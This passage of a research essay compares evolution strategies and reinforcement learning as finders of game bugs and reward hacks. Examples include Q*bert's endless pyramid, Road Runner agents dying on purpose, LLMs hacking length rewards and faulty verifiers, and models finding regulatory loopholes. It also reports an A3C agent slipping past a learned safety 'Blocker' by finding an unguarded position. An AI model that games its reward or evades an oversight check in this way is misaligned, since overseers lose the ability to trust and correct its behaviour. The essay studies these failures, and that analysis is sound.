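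These strategies are hardly exploits. Kung-Fu Master allows crouching, and a tactic that a human player adopts after learning of it is a good tactic. The strategies are also not memorised sequences, and the sticky actions in this experiment barely affect a program that keeps pressing the same buttons.

### Longer training in Freiburg and at IBM

The Freiburg group returned to canonical ES in 2019. Fuks and colleagues began training with episodes limited to half the average length of a randomly played game, and doubled the limit as training went on. Shorter games let the search test more policies in the same time. In the better of two schedules, the first stage lasted 20 minutes and each later stage lasted twice as long as the one before. Over nine games, this schedule raised scores above those of ordinary canonical ES by an average of 80 per cent after two hours and 32 per cent after ten.

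Short episodes can keep an agent from reaching rewards that come late in a game. In Space Invaders, after two hours of training, the agent had never played long enough to meet the mother ship, which is worth a lot of points, and it still trailed ordinary canonical ES after ten hours. The Q*bert bug also starts only after a completed round, so a search with short episodes would probably find it later. The researchers complain that policies trained by canonical ES look poor to a human observer. For example, a Pong player with a good score misses easy balls. They report no exploits and do not mention Q*bert or its bug.

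*Accelerating Deep Neuroevolution on Distributed FPGAs for Reinforcement Learning Problems* (Asseman, Antoine and Ozcan, 2020) reports the largest of these experiments. It ran on an IBM machine with hundreds of FPGAs, which are chips whose circuits can be reconfigured for a particular task. The chips implemented both the Atari console and the neural network, and ran 832 copies at once at about a million frames a second. The algorithm was essentially that of Such and colleagues, but the network was much smaller, with 134,272 weights. It was trained five times on each of 59 games, and each run used six billion frames and took two and a half hours.

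Their average Q*bert score was 8,378 after 200 million frames, 9,730 after a billion and 10,023 after six billion. DQN reached 9,876 under similar rules. None of the final policies can have used the endless pyramid in its test games. Episodes lasted at most five minutes, and the bug would yield roughly 177,000 points in that time. The published average covers five runs with five test games each, so a single game with the bug would have raised the overall average by about 7,000 points and that run's average by about 35,000, but the spread between runs was only about 2,400.

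Unlike the 2014 players, these agents scored enough to have finished a round or two and reached the point where the bug can start. Even after 30 billion frames of Q*bert, they did not use the exploit regularly. However, Asseman and colleagues used sticky actions, unlike the Freiburg experiments, and a genetic algorithm instead of an evolution strategy. Their result doesn't show whether either difference mattered. It also doesn't rule out the smaller Q*bert bug, because a player who lures Coily over the edge 20 times earns 10,000 points, which looks the same as ordinary play in an average score.

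In Pitfall, Tennis and Double Dunk, the search settled on an unintended strategy. The first attempts at playing these games lose points, so the agents avoided playing and kept the score at zero. In Tennis, this was better than DQN's average of −23.9. Other methods had already produced such policies in the first ALE experiments, so they are not unique to evolution.

The IBM scores also allow a rough check on the loops found in 2014. In Krull, the IBM agents averaged 10,114 points in at most five minutes. The 2014 HyperNEAT player scored 23,890 in at most 14 minutes, a slightly lower rate if both played to the time limit. The IBM agents may well have found the same loop again. In Elevator Action they reached only 6,892, well below the 2014 rate. Sticky actions may explain this, since they would disrupt a loop that depends on timed jumps, but the networks and methods differed too.

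### Exploits that nobody looked for

If a paper mentions no exploit, that is only weak evidence that none occurred, because few researchers watch every policy play. Asseman and colleagues trained 295 final networks and describe the behaviour of a few. Hausknecht and colleagues list 488 scores, and their project page presents 16 videos. When their simplest method beat the human records in Bowling, Kung-Fu Master and Video Pinball, they wrote that explaining why would require analysing the games.

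In Defender, the programs of Wilson and colleagues averaged 993,010 points, slightly more than the Q*bert score that made the news in the same year. HyperNEAT had scored 14,620 and the better version of A3C 233,022, and the best human score that Hausknecht and colleagues could find was 550,000. A program of at most 40 operations reportedly reached this average after 10,000 practice games, in episodes of only 18,000 frames. The five runs also agreed to within about 0.3 per cent, which is odd for a game full of moving enemies. This looks more like a fault in the game or in the code that reads the score than like good play. It is unclear whether the score reset that Toromanoff and colleagues found in Defender is related. Wilson and colleagues list the score in a table but do not discuss it.

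The table lists what the researchers themselves described.

| Experiment | Games | Search per run | Episode limit | Q*bert score | Bug exploits and unintended strategies reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausknecht and colleagues | 61 | 15,000 episodes | 50,000 frames | 695 to 2,165 | Possible bug in Elevator Action; unintended strategies in Krull and Beam Rider |
| Such and colleagues | 13 | 1 billion frames, later 6 billion | 20,000 frames | Not tested | None |
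| Wilson and colleagues | 61 | 10,000 episodes | 18,000 frames | 770 | None, but simple repetitive play in Kung-Fu Master and Centipede; Defender score unexplained |
| Fuks and colleagues | 9 | 10 hours on 400 processors | Doubles during training | Not tested | None |
| Asseman and colleagues | 59 | 6 billion frames | 5 minutes | 10,023 | Unintended strategy of not playing in Pitfall, Tennis and Double Dunk |

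## Game exploits found by reinforcement learning agents

The RL agents of 2016 and 2017 scored much higher on Q*bert than most evolved players. Salimans and colleagues list 13,752 points for A3C after a day of training, 15,759 for A2C, and 147.5 for their evolution strategy. Several successors of DQN scored higher than A2C, and one averaged more than half a million points.

That agent was QR-DQN, which *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, October 2017) presented in two versions. The A3C and A2C scores in the table come from Salimans and colleagues, and the others come from the QR-DQN paper. The two sources used different test rules, so small gaps between their scores mean little.

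| Player | Average Q*bert score |
|---|---|
| Random play | 164 |
| DQN | 13,117 |
| Human baseline | 13,455 |
| A3C | 13,752 |
| A2C | 15,759 |
| DQN with two later improvements (prioritised replay and duelling networks) | 18,760 |
| C51 | 23,784 |
| QR-DQN-0 | 26,646 |
| QR-DQN-1 | 572,510 |

### The record of 24,000 points

When the Freiburg preprint came out, the Q*bert record was 572,510 points. This is about 24 times the figure in the anecdote collection by Lehman and colleagues, who write that the Freiburg exploit raised the record from around 24,000. Their figure matches C51's score, which both agents in the QR-DQN paper had passed four months before the preprint.

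The scores in the table are also averages over many games, while "close to a million" refers to single games. The Freiburg policy averaged 263,242, less than half of QR-DQN-1's average, so the evolution strategy did not set a Q*bert record by the usual measure of average score. It may have set a single-game record, but Dabney and colleagues do not publish single-game scores.

### How QR-DQN learns

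DQN predicts one number for each action, the average total of discounted future rewards. If an action brings 10 points half the time and nothing otherwise, DQN learns the number 5, which doesn't show that there are two outcomes. Distributional RL predicts how likely each outcome is. C51, an earlier agent of this kind, places evenly spaced points along a fixed range of values and learns a probability for each point.

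QR-DQN fixes the probabilities and learns the values. For each action it outputs 200 numbers, each with a probability of 1/200. Every number θ has its own level τ, from 0.0025 to 0.9975, and should end up above that share of the possible outcomes. The loss for a target z is

ρ(u) = u · (τ − 1[u < 0]), where u = z − θ

The term 1[u < 0] equals 1 if the target is below the prediction and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.9, a target above the prediction pulls it up with a force of 0.9, and a target below pulls it down with a force of 0.1. The forces balance when nine in ten targets are below the prediction. The targets have the same form as in DQN, r + γθⱼ(s′, a*), with one target for each of the 200 numbers for the best next action a*.

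QR-DQN-1 modifies this loss, which QR-DQN-0 uses unchanged. When a target is less than 1 away from the prediction, the pull in QR-DQN-1 weakens in proportion to the distance, so the numbers settle more smoothly. Both versions can represent rare, very high returns, but they choose the action whose 200 numbers have the highest average instead of favoring actions for a small chance of such a return.

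C51 can't represent a value above the top of its range, so it would rate a bug worth more than that no higher than any other action at the top. QR-DQN has no such limit, which could help it learn an exploit. But this can't be the whole explanation, because QR-DQN-0 has no limit either and scored 26,646. The two versions of QR-DQN differ only in how they treat small errors, which is unlikely to make one 21 times as good at playing Q*bert. More probably, one training run found a behaviour that the other missed.

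### The best of about 200 tests

Dabney and colleagues measured these scores with what they call the best agent protocol. After every million frames of training, they froze the network and let it play for 500,000 frames. Each test game began with up to 30 idle actions, and the agent chose one action in a thousand at random. They recorded the average score from each test and kept the highest. Training lasted 200 million frames, so each published score is the highest average from about 200 tests.

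This procedure favours rare exploits. If each test had a 1 per cent chance of catching the network using a bug, and the tests were independent, the chance of catching it at least once in 200 tests would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. The real chance would be lower because successive networks resemble each other. Even so, an agent could find a bug, use it in one test and unlearn it in the next million frames, and the published score would still include the exploit.

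An RL agent's policy can change greatly from one moment to the next during training. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) penalised an A3C agent for moving its paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong. After the agent had mastered the game, its probability of making the forbidden move varied between one in a billion and three in ten as training continued. They attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier as it learns new things.

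Each QR-DQN test also had room for only a few long games. A test lasted 500,000 frames, or 139 minutes at normal speed, which is enough for fewer than five 30-minute games. If an exploit kept games running to the time limit, the average score would depend on that handful of games. The Freiburg group tested the final network of each run over 30 games, rather than picking the best network found during training.

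Retesting a network on new games is a simple way to keep a lucky first test from inflating its score. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga et al., 2021) compared a selection of saved networks over 100 games each, tested the best one on 1,000 new games, and used only the average from the new games as the final score. A similar retest would have shown how reliably the best QR-DQN-1 network reached its Q*bert score.

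QR-DQN-1's Q*bert score also affected its comparison with QR-DQN-0. Dabney and colleagues convert scores to a scale on which random play is 0 per cent and the human baseline is 100. On this scale, QR-DQN-1 reached about 4,306 per cent in Q*bert and QR-DQN-0 reached 199. Averaged over 57 games, that gap adds 72 percentage points to QR-DQN-1's lead in the mean. The published means are 915 per cent for QR-DQN-1 and 881 for QR-DQN-0, so QR-DQN-0 would have had the higher mean without Q*bert. The medians, 211 and 199 per cent respectively, hardly depend on the size of any single score.

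### What could earn 572,510 points

Dabney and colleagues do not describe how QR-DQN-1 played, so it is a conjecture that the agent found the endless pyramid. The scoring rate narrows the possibilities, but calculating it requires the time limit, which the paper does not state. The 2015 DQN experiments used a five-minute limit. Averaging 572,510 points in that time would take about 1,900 points a second, more than three times the rate of the endless pyramid. The limit was therefore almost certainly longer, and 30 minutes was common.

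The average score works out to 318 points a second over 30 minutes. At 3,625 points per completed round, a player would need to finish a round every 11 seconds to match that rate, but from the second level on, colouring the cubes alone takes longer. A player relying on luring Coily over the edge would need to do it every 1.6 seconds. The endless pyramid yields roughly 590 points a second, which is enough to reach the average.

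An exploit that worked only some of the time could also produce an average of this size. Four games that ran to the time limit would use 432,000 of the 500,000 test frames. If each scored about a million, and three or four ordinary games used the remaining frames, the average would be between about 510,000 and 580,000. Other combinations could give the same average, and so could another bug. A video or a log of the individual rewards would show which explanation is correct.

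A large jump in score can also come from an ordinary skill rather than an exploit. In the same set of results, C51 scored 266,434 in Seaquest, compared with 8,268 for QR-DQN-1 and 42,055 for the human baseline. An agent that learns to surface for air, which most of the Freiburg agents did not, can keep playing for much longer. That skill alone might explain the gap.

It is also unclear how many runs of QR-DQN-1 reached such scores in Q*bert. The learning curves in the paper show only the average and standard deviation of three runs. DQN Zoo, a collection of reference programs that Quan and Ostrovski released in 2020, includes results from five runs of QR-DQN-1 on each of the 57 games. Anyone could use them to check how many of the five Q*bert runs reached six-figure scores.

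Lhéritier and Bondoux (2022), in *A Cramér Distance perspective on Quantile Regression based Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, used the DQN Zoo results to recalculate the medians over all games with the best agent protocol:

| Agent | Median in the QR-DQN paper | Median from DQN Zoo, five runs |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 79% | 85% |
| C51 | 178% | 183% |
| QR-DQN-1 | 211% | 182% |

QR-DQN-1's lead over C51 disappeared. The original result may have been partly due to a lucky run, but differences between the programs could also explain the change. A median over 57 games doesn't show how the score changed in any single game, so the Q*bert score could have risen or fallen.

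For their own experiments, Lhéritier and Bondoux matched their settings to DQN Zoo, including a 30-minute limit, clipped rewards and a discount factor of 0.99. If the original QR-DQN runs used the same settings and QR-DQN-1 did find the endless pyramid, clipping and discounting did not prevent an RL agent from exploiting it.

### Later scores, with and without sticky actions

Q*bert scores were much lower with sticky actions. Ecoffet and colleagues collected published results for 23 algorithms and variants tested this way. The best Q*bert average was 26,172, almost the same as QR-DQN-0's score without sticky actions. Lower scores would be expected if random delays make a timed exploit unreliable, but the algorithms and the amount of training also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sticky actions.

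DeepMind's Agent57 (2020) beat the human baseline in all 57 games, but Ecoffet and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it was tested under mostly deterministic conditions. Beating the human baseline is also weak evidence that an agent used an exploit. In Q*bert, an agent can pass the baseline of 13,455 points by finishing four ordinary rounds.

The same paper contains a much higher Q*bert score from a method that does not train a network at first. Go-Explore keeps an archive of the situations it has reached. It shrinks each screen image until similar situations look identical, and it treats every group of identical images as one cell. For each cell it stores a saved state of the emulator and the best known series of actions leading there. The search then repeats four steps:

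1. It picks a cell from the archive, usually one that it has seldom visited.
2. It restores the emulator to the saved state.
3. It takes 100 random actions, with a 95 per cent chance each time of repeating the previous one.
4. It adds any new cells to the archive. If it has found a better route to a known cell, it replaces the old route.

After two billion frames, ten times as many as in QR-DQN's training, this search averaged 999,975 points in Q*bert over five runs. A fault in ALE kept scores below one million. Since Q*bert scores move in steps of 25, the highest possible score was 999,975, and all five runs must have reached it. Scores in at least seven other games also ended above 990,000.

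These scores don't prove that Go-Explore used a bug, because it could also have reached them through ordinary play. Its episodes could last 400,000 frames, or 111 minutes. A player who survives that long needs only 150 points a second to reach a million, or one ordinary round every 24 seconds. Go-Explore can return to a saved state after a fatal mistake, so it can build such a long game from many lucky segments. The endless pyramid would have been a quicker way to reach the same score.

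Ecoffet and colleagues normally follow the search with a second phase, which trains a network on the recorded actions to play with sticky actions. This phase takes a lot of computation, and they ran it on only 11 games. Q*bert was not one of them, so its million-point runs are still fixed sequences of button presses.

The million-point fault may also have affected other Q*bert results. On the endless pyramid, the score rises by about 590 points a second and reaches a million after roughly 28 minutes, just beyond the Freiburg time limit. Under a 30-minute limit, the recorded score could have stopped rising, or fallen, before the game ended.

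### Dying on purpose in Road Runner

In Road Runner, the player is a bird that earns points by eating seed and by knocking out the coyote that chases it. The bird can easily escape on Level 1, but an agent takes a long time to master Level 2. Saunders and colleagues describe a "Score Exploit" in which an RL agent gets itself killed at a precise moment, which makes the game repeat part of Level 1, where the agent earns more points than it could on Level 2. They cite a 2016 paper on exploration for the discovery.

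This is an unintended strategy by the definitions used here, because the rule that takes a life and sends the player back appears to work as designed. The agent benefits from the penalty because it plays the next level badly. The strategy resembles the Krull loop that Hausknecht and colleagues found.

The strategy also stalls learning, because an agent that keeps returning to Level 1 gets little practice on Level 2. Saunders and colleagues call it a local optimum where a human player would never get stuck.

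The researchers found the exploit while testing a safety method. For the first four and a half hours of training, a person watched the agent and blocked every action that was about to lose a life on Level 1. A second network, the Blocker, then learned from these decisions and took over for the rest of training. The agent received a penalty whenever the Blocker stopped it. The researchers divided the A3C agent's rewards by 100 but did not clip them, so large rewards kept their relative size.

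An early version of the Blocker seemed to work for the first 16 million frames of training, during which the agent rarely died. Then the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without supervision. Videos showed that the Blocker was still preventing the usual version of the trick, but the agent had found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. This position looks different from the rest of the game, which is presumably why the Blocker failed to detect the danger. In preliminary experiments, agents had found other gaps in an even earlier Blocker.

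The researchers went back to the 20,000 frames that they had used to train the Blocker, spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels and trained it again. The table gives the death rates:

| Supervision in Road Runner | Deaths on Level 1 per 10,000 frames |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| Early Blocker | 20 |
| Blocker with corrected labels | 1 |

The second version of the trick is good evidence that RL can find an exploit more than once. The agent had no access to the Blocker's code or its training images. It tried actions partly at random, and whenever a death in an unguarded place led to more points, training made the preceding actions more likely. Like the Q*bert bug at Freiburg, the new version took a long time to appear, and researchers who stopped after 10 million frames would have missed it.

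### Refusing to play

Deep RL agents probably also learn the unintended strategy of not playing, which the IBM agents used in Pitfall, Tennis and Double Dunk. In the QR-DQN paper's results, C51, both versions of QR-DQN and the agent with prioritised replay and duelling networks score exactly 0.0 in Pitfall, where random play loses 229 points. The agent with prioritised replay and duelling networks also scores exactly 0.0 in Tennis. The paper doesn't describe the agents' behaviour, but an agent that avoids playing would get these scores.

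Better learning can remove the incentive to use an exploit. In Tennis, C51 and both versions of QR-DQN scored more than 23 out of a maximum of 24, so they had learned to win. Agents have more trouble getting past the early losses in Pitfall. Go-Explore's trained networks averaged 6,954 points, while the best earlier result with sticky actions was zero.

### A fault in Montezuma's Revenge

A second version of Go-Explore trains a network from the start with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method. This version can't restore saved states, so the network has to play its way back to a cell before exploring from there. The network receives a reward of 1 for each intermediate cell on the route and 3 for the last, plus the game's own rewards, clipped to between −2 and 2.

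For this version in Montezuma's Revenge, Ecoffet and colleagues ended every episode at the first death because of a bug in ALE. In all their other Atari experiments, an episode continued until the player had lost every life. This fix suggests that dying could give the agent an advantage later in the same episode, which ending the episode would prevent.

If agents had been giving up lives for that reason, they were exploiting a bug, whereas the similar behaviour in Road Runner was an unintended strategy. Unlike the Q*bert bug, which is in the cartridge, the fault in Montezuma's Revenge would be in the emulator, so a player with the original console could not use it. With the rule in place, the agents still averaged 97,728 points, more than 20 times the human average of 4,753.

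## Whether method or compute made bug exploitation more likely

The idea that simple search with a lot of computing power is especially prone to bug exploits combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that a search is more likely to exploit a bug if it runs longer or on more processors. The second is that black-box search exploits bugs more often than RL does with the same amount of compute.

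The best argument for compute is that no Freiburg policy used the endless pyramid after two hours of training, but one did after ten. A search that plays more games also has more chances to find something rare, whatever its method.

The best argument for method is that canonical ES ranked candidates by their full game scores, so points from the exploit counted in full toward a candidate's rank. Noise in the weights also makes each candidate behave consistently, which might help it complete an odd but regular series of moves. Chrabaszcz and colleagues list better exploration as a possible advantage of ES and note that separate runs can end in qualitatively different solutions. But they claim only that ES exploits the environment on some games, and they say it gets stuck on others. In Enduro, a racing game, most of their runs learned to stay in the middle of the road and accelerate, and the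 car bounced back whenever it hit a rival. They believe ES has trouble leaving such a solution because it already scores far more than random play.

### One exploit in three runs

One of the three canonical runs ended with the endless pyramid, which says very little about how often this happens. A 95 per cent confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. Its lower limit here is the rate p at which three runs would produce one or more exploits only 2.5 per cent of the time:

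1 − (1 − p)³ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.8%

The upper limit is the rate at which three runs would produce no more than one exploit only 2.5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² = 0.025, so p ≈ 91%

The bug could turn up in one run out of a hundred or in nine out of ten.

Freiburg's version of OpenAI ES had the same budget and never settled on the endless pyramid in three runs. That result is compatible with any rate from 0 to 71 per cent, a range that overlaps almost completely with the one for canonical ES. If both methods were equally prone to the bug, a single exploit among the six runs would fall in the canonical group half the time. Three runs per method could not have shown a statistically significant difference at the usual threshold of 0.05, because even three exploits against none gives a p-value of 0.1 in Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts.

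The comparison between "1 hour" and "5 hours" is equally weak evidence, because the two columns show the same three runs at different times. One run changed its behaviour sometime between its second and tenth hours, so it did need the extra time, but nobody has trained enough others to say whether it was typical. The Freiburg researchers also never varied the number of processors, so their experiment can't show whether using 400 mattered.

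Chrabaszcz and colleagues also tried five other values of μ, the number of parents, with three runs for each. They plotted the final scores but did not describe how those policies played. If just one of the 18 runs contained an exploit, the interval would narrow to between 0.1 and 27 per cent; if five did, it would be between 10 and 53 per cent. Pooling the runs assumes that μ does not affect the rate, which is doubtful because μ determines how much weight a few lucky offspring receive. The researchers also chose μ = 50 after comparing the settings. If the million-point run influenced that choice, one in three is probably too high an estimate.

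The main comparison also covered eight games, with three runs of each of two methods per game, or 48 runs in all. If each run had a 2 per cent chance of ending in a spectacular exploit, the chance of seeing at least one in 48 runs would be 62 per cent, so an experiment of this size can easily produce one even if exploits are rare.

### How more search could help

The calculation behind that last figure is also the main theoretical argument for compute. If every try has the same chance p of triggering a bug, the chance that n independent tries all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one discovery is

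P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A run of 1,000 rounds with 798 offspring each plays 798,000 games. The Freiburg runs lasted up to a few thousand rounds. If one game in a million triggers the bug, the chance of finding it is 15 per cent in the first fifth of the run and 55 per cent over the whole run. With ten times as many games, the chance exceeds 99.9 per cent. More search raises the chance a great deal when np, the expected number of games that trigger the bug, is near 1, and hardly at all when the bug is far rarer or far more common.

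Neither assumption holds well for an evolution strategy. The 798 offspring in a generation all start from one centre, so if that centre is far from triggering the bug, most of them are too. p is zero for a policy that can't complete a pyramid, so the number of Q*bert rounds the search has completed matters more than the number of frames it has played. Two of Freiburg's three OpenAI ES runs scored 1,400 and 1,250 points at the first snapshot, well short of the 3,625 for a completed round. A2C averaged 15,759, which suggests several completed rounds per game, so by this count the RL agents had plenty of chances to trigger the bug.

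Variety among the candidates can improve the odds. Ba and colleagues prove this for language models, where each perturbed copy of a model has its own probability pᵢ of answering a question correctly. If every copy answers once, the chance of at least one correct answer is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N) ≥ 1 − (1 − p̄)ᴺ

where p̄ is the average of the probabilities. The right-hand side describes N answers from a single model of average ability. With 100 copies and an average of 1 per cent, it comes to 63 per cent. If one copy always succeeds and the other 99 never do, the average is still 1 per cent but success is certain. For a bug that every candidate triggers only once in a million games, the two sides are almost equal. Variety helps when a few candidates trigger the bug reliably.

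Their experiments agree with the theory. They gave ES and GRPO, the RL method for language models, the same amount of computation and counted how often at least one of 16 or 32 answers was correct. ES did better on average. In the easier of two settings, GRPO did worse than the untrained model at both 16 and 32 answers in 15 of 18 comparisons, although it improved single answers more than ES did. Ba and colleagues counted correct answers, not exploits. A search that reaches more of the rare correct answers would presumably also reach more of the rare exploits, but that is a guess.

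### From a discovery to a trained policy

An offspring that finds a bug does not take over the search, because the centre moves only about 8 per cent of the way towards even the best offspring. The formula for P covers only the discovery of a bug, not its adoption by the final policy.

Ba and colleagues work out when an advantage in the population reaches the centre. The weighting must favour candidates that are better at the behaviour, and the new centre must behave much like the weighted mixture of those candidates. Their proof guarantees an improvement only if the gain from the weighting exceeds an allowance for the mismatch between mixture and centre. A bug that depends on a narrow combination of network weights could easily fail this condition, because the average of ten networks that trigger the bug may not trigger it.

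Offspring can perform differently from the centre. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) tests ES on two language models with seven billion weights, using Sudoku and arithmetic puzzles, and on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. For nearly all of the training, the offspring did worse than the centre they came from, yet the centre kept improving. Averaging cancels much of the damage that the noise does to individual networks. A record of the best offspring scores therefore can't show what the centre has learned, and an experiment on exploits would have to test both the offspring and the centre.

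The Freiburg training curves are evidence that exploitation does not rise steadily with compute. Both methods often spent long periods on a plateau, where each round draws its offspring from almost the same distribution of networks as the round before. If none of those networks leads to the bug, another hour of training adds many games, but the chance of finding the bug in each game stays close to zero. That chance would then rise in jumps, when the centre of the distribution moves somewhere new. Starting a new run may then be a better way to find the bug than continuing the old one. If a new run has a 10 per cent chance of ending in an exploit, ten runs have about a 65 per cent chance of producing at least one.

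A model needs very little compute to adopt an exploit that is already common in its outputs. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports an experiment with GRPO in which a faulty checking program decided which answers to reward. The share of accepted answers that were wrong rose during training from 56.2 to 97.8 per cent, while correct answers fell from 30.5 to 2.2 per cent of the total. All five runs moved in the same direction, and each had sampled only 320 answers. The model did not have to discover the exploit, because more than half of its rewarded answers already relied on it before training. The compute an exploit needs probably depends mostly on how rare it is before training.

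### Unequal budgets and unequal rules

The method claim needs ES and RL agents with similar budgets, and the published Q*bert results don't supply them.

| Experiment | Frames per run | Use of the endless pyramid |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical ES, "1 hour" | Up to 1 billion | None in three runs |
| Canonical ES, "5 hours" | Not published, probably several billion | One in three runs |
| OpenAI ES (Freiburg), "5 hours" | Not published, probably several billion | None in three runs |
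| IBM's genetic algorithm, with sticky actions | 6 billion | None in five runs |
| A3C | 320 million | Very unlikely at an average of 13,752 points |
| QR-DQN-1 | 200 million | Unknown, average of 572,510 points |

The ES runs that failed to find the bug had more experience than either RL agent. If QR-DQN-1 got its score from the endless pyramid, RL found it with a fifth of the frames allowed for the first Freiburg snapshot, when no ES policy was using it. That would be strong evidence against the claim that the method made exploitation more likely, but QR-DQN-1's use of the endless pyramid remains a conjecture.

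The answer also depends on how compute is measured, because an RL agent does more arithmetic per frame. The comparison favours RL when the number of games is equal, but it may favour ES when processor time is equal. A full Freiburg run took 4,000 processor-hours. On the 16 cores that its paper reports, A3C took about 400 for one day of training and about 1,500 for four days. The same problem arises with language models. *ESSA* (2025), which presents an evolution strategy for training them, reports that the method can need substantially more reward evaluations than GRPO. Leaving out the backward pass can offset some of that extra computation if evaluating an answer takes little compute.

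Besides the method, the experiments differed in reward clipping, discounting, random actions, the handling of lost lives, time limits and the choice of which network to report. The networks also differed slightly, because Chrabaszcz and colleagues added batch normalisation to DQN's design and replaced its activation function, the formula that turns a neuron's input into its output. Most of the differences in training rules made an exploit more attractive in the Freiburg experiments, but picking the best network to report made one more likely to show up in the RL results.

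### Tools that look for bugs on purpose

Research on automated game testing is a natural place to look for a direct comparison, because game companies have a use for programs that find exploits. *Wuji* (2019) describes a tool that uses both evolution and deep RL. The tool rewards agents for winning and for exploring, because some bugs appear only after a player gets past difficult stages. In two commercial games, it found three previously unknown bugs, which the developers confirmed.

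According to *Using Reinforcement Learning for Load Testing of Video Games* (2022), Wuji was also tested on a simple maze game, and it looks for crashes, situations the agent can't win, games that are too easy or too hard, and states that should be impossible. The endless pyramid would probably fit one of the last two, since the game neither ends nor moves on.

Because Wuji combines the two methods, its results don't show how much each contributed to finding bugs. Measuring that would require bug counts for each method alone, over the same number of games. *A Lightweight Approach of Human-Like Playtesting* (2021) calls Wuji the state of the art but includes no experimental comparison with it, because its researchers could not obtain the program even after contacting Wuji's developers.

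RL without evolution can also find exploits. In *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues (2020) used it to test first-person shooters, where it increased test coverage and uncovered exploits. This doesn't show whether RL or evolution finds more of them.

Game-testing tools and Atari searches reward different behaviour. Wuji rewards agents for reaching new places, while the Freiburg search rewarded only points and would not have favoured a bug that crashed the game. Many testing studies also rely on bugs that the researchers already know about. *Towards Automated Video Game Testing* (2022) collected views from people in the industry, one of whom objected to a study with planted bugs: "You don't want to find the bugs you already know about". But a known bug is useful for measuring how often agents find it, because a program can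 recognise it every time.

### Reward hacking in language models

The closest thing to a direct comparison of ES and RL on exploits comes from language models. In the experiment on short answers by Qiu and colleagues, the RL method GRPO sometimes learned to produce nonsense symbols and ES did not, which is the opposite of what the Q*bert story suggests.

The reward was the negative difference in length between the model's answer and the shortest correct one:

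R = −|length of answer − length of shortest correct answer|

The training set had only two questions, a sum (3 + 5) and whether penguins can fly. Both methods ran for 1,000 updates, generating 30 answers per question in each update. The test then used eight new questions, with 20 answers to each. GRPO produced nonsense answers only when its penalty for diverging from the original model was zero or very weak (0.01).

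Qiu and colleagues give a second explanation, based on randomness. GRPO samples each piece of text at random, so it can produce a single nonsense symbol that happens to earn a reward, and training then makes that symbol more likely. Their ES always picks the most probable next piece, and all its variation comes from the weights. If the same explanation applied to Atari, RL would be more likely than ES to find bugs that depend on one odd move, since DQN and A3C also try random actions.

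The experiment is a poor model of Q*bert in one important respect, because its exploit earns no more than a correct answer can. A correct answer of the shortest possible length and a nonsense string of the same length both earn the maximum reward of zero. In Q*bert, the endless pyramid scored nearly 60 times as much as the next-best canonical run. ES avoided an exploit that offered no extra reward, which leaves open whether it would avoid one that offered far more.

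The samples are also small, with four runs per setting, and Qiu and colleagues don't say how many of the GRPO runs hacked the reward. Their main table lists two ES settings, or eight runs, and no hacking in eight runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 37 per cent. Reward hacking occurred in two GRPO settings, which also had eight runs in total. The difference would be significant by Fisher's exact test only if at least five of those eight GRPO runs hacked the reward.

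Another possible reason is that ES changes the model's behaviour less. Qiu and colleagues found that it moved the model's output probabilities less than GRPO did for a similar reward. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) show in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* that this doesn't hold generally. They trained a model with four billion weights on four tasks in a row, without a penalty for either method. On the first task, ES again changed the outputs slightly less (a KL divergence of 0.21 against 0.38). Later, training on mathematics shifted the model's chemistry answers by 0.62 under ES and by 0.01 under GRPO. On average, the ratio of side effects to intended change was more than twice as high for ES, although it varied a lot across the three runs.

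### Evolved plans and loopholes in rules

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, compared how well RL and an evolutionary search found loopholes when given the same number of tries. They built 72 simulated sets of rules, covering areas such as finance and immigration. For 32 of them, they took real regulations and removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes. A language model that had not been told to look for loopholes proposed plans, and a simulator scored the outcomes. Each successful loophole led to a new rule against it, so the search had to keep finding others.

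The RL method changed the model's weights, while the evolutionary method, EvoPrompt, kept them fixed and used a language model to combine and mutate written plans. Of the two simpler baselines, one sampled all its plans in a single pass without feedback, and the other prompted the unchanged model again after every new rule.

| Method | Known loopholes found in the real regulations | Share of plans that matched a known loophole |
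|---|---|---|
| RL | 61% | 91% |
| Single pass | 54% | 84% |
| EvoPrompt | 53% | 79% |
| Repeated prompting | 43% | 79% |

RL found the most loopholes, but it led EvoPrompt by only one percentage point when only each method's first strategy was counted. In the invented sets of rules, EvoPrompt tied with RL in one group (both 52 per cent) and beat it in the other (59 against 52 per cent). RL also produced a larger share of plans that matched no loophole on the list. The language model that judged quality rated EvoPrompt's plans as more severe but less feasible, and Liu and colleagues suspect that EvoPrompt made up details of the institutions.

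The single pass matters most for the question of compute because it did as well as evolution on the real regulations with the same number of tries, but without learning or selection. The number of attempts seems to explain much of the success in finding loopholes that an unchanged model can already produce. The Q*bert bug is different, because an untrained network would first have to learn to colour the cubes.

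The results don't carry over directly to Atari, because EvoPrompt searches through text that a trained model has written, while canonical ES adds noise to 1.7 million weights that start out random. But they don't support the idea that evolution is generally better at finding exploits, since which method did better depended on the set of rules.

### An experiment that could separate the two

A proper test would train ES and an RL method on Q*bert under the same rules, with the same number of frames, and count the runs that end in the exploit. The number of runs follows from the difference it should be able to detect. Suppose that one method ends in the exploit in 10 per cent of runs (p₁) and the other in 40 per cent (p₂), with an average of 25 per cent (p̄). For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the standard formula is

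n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

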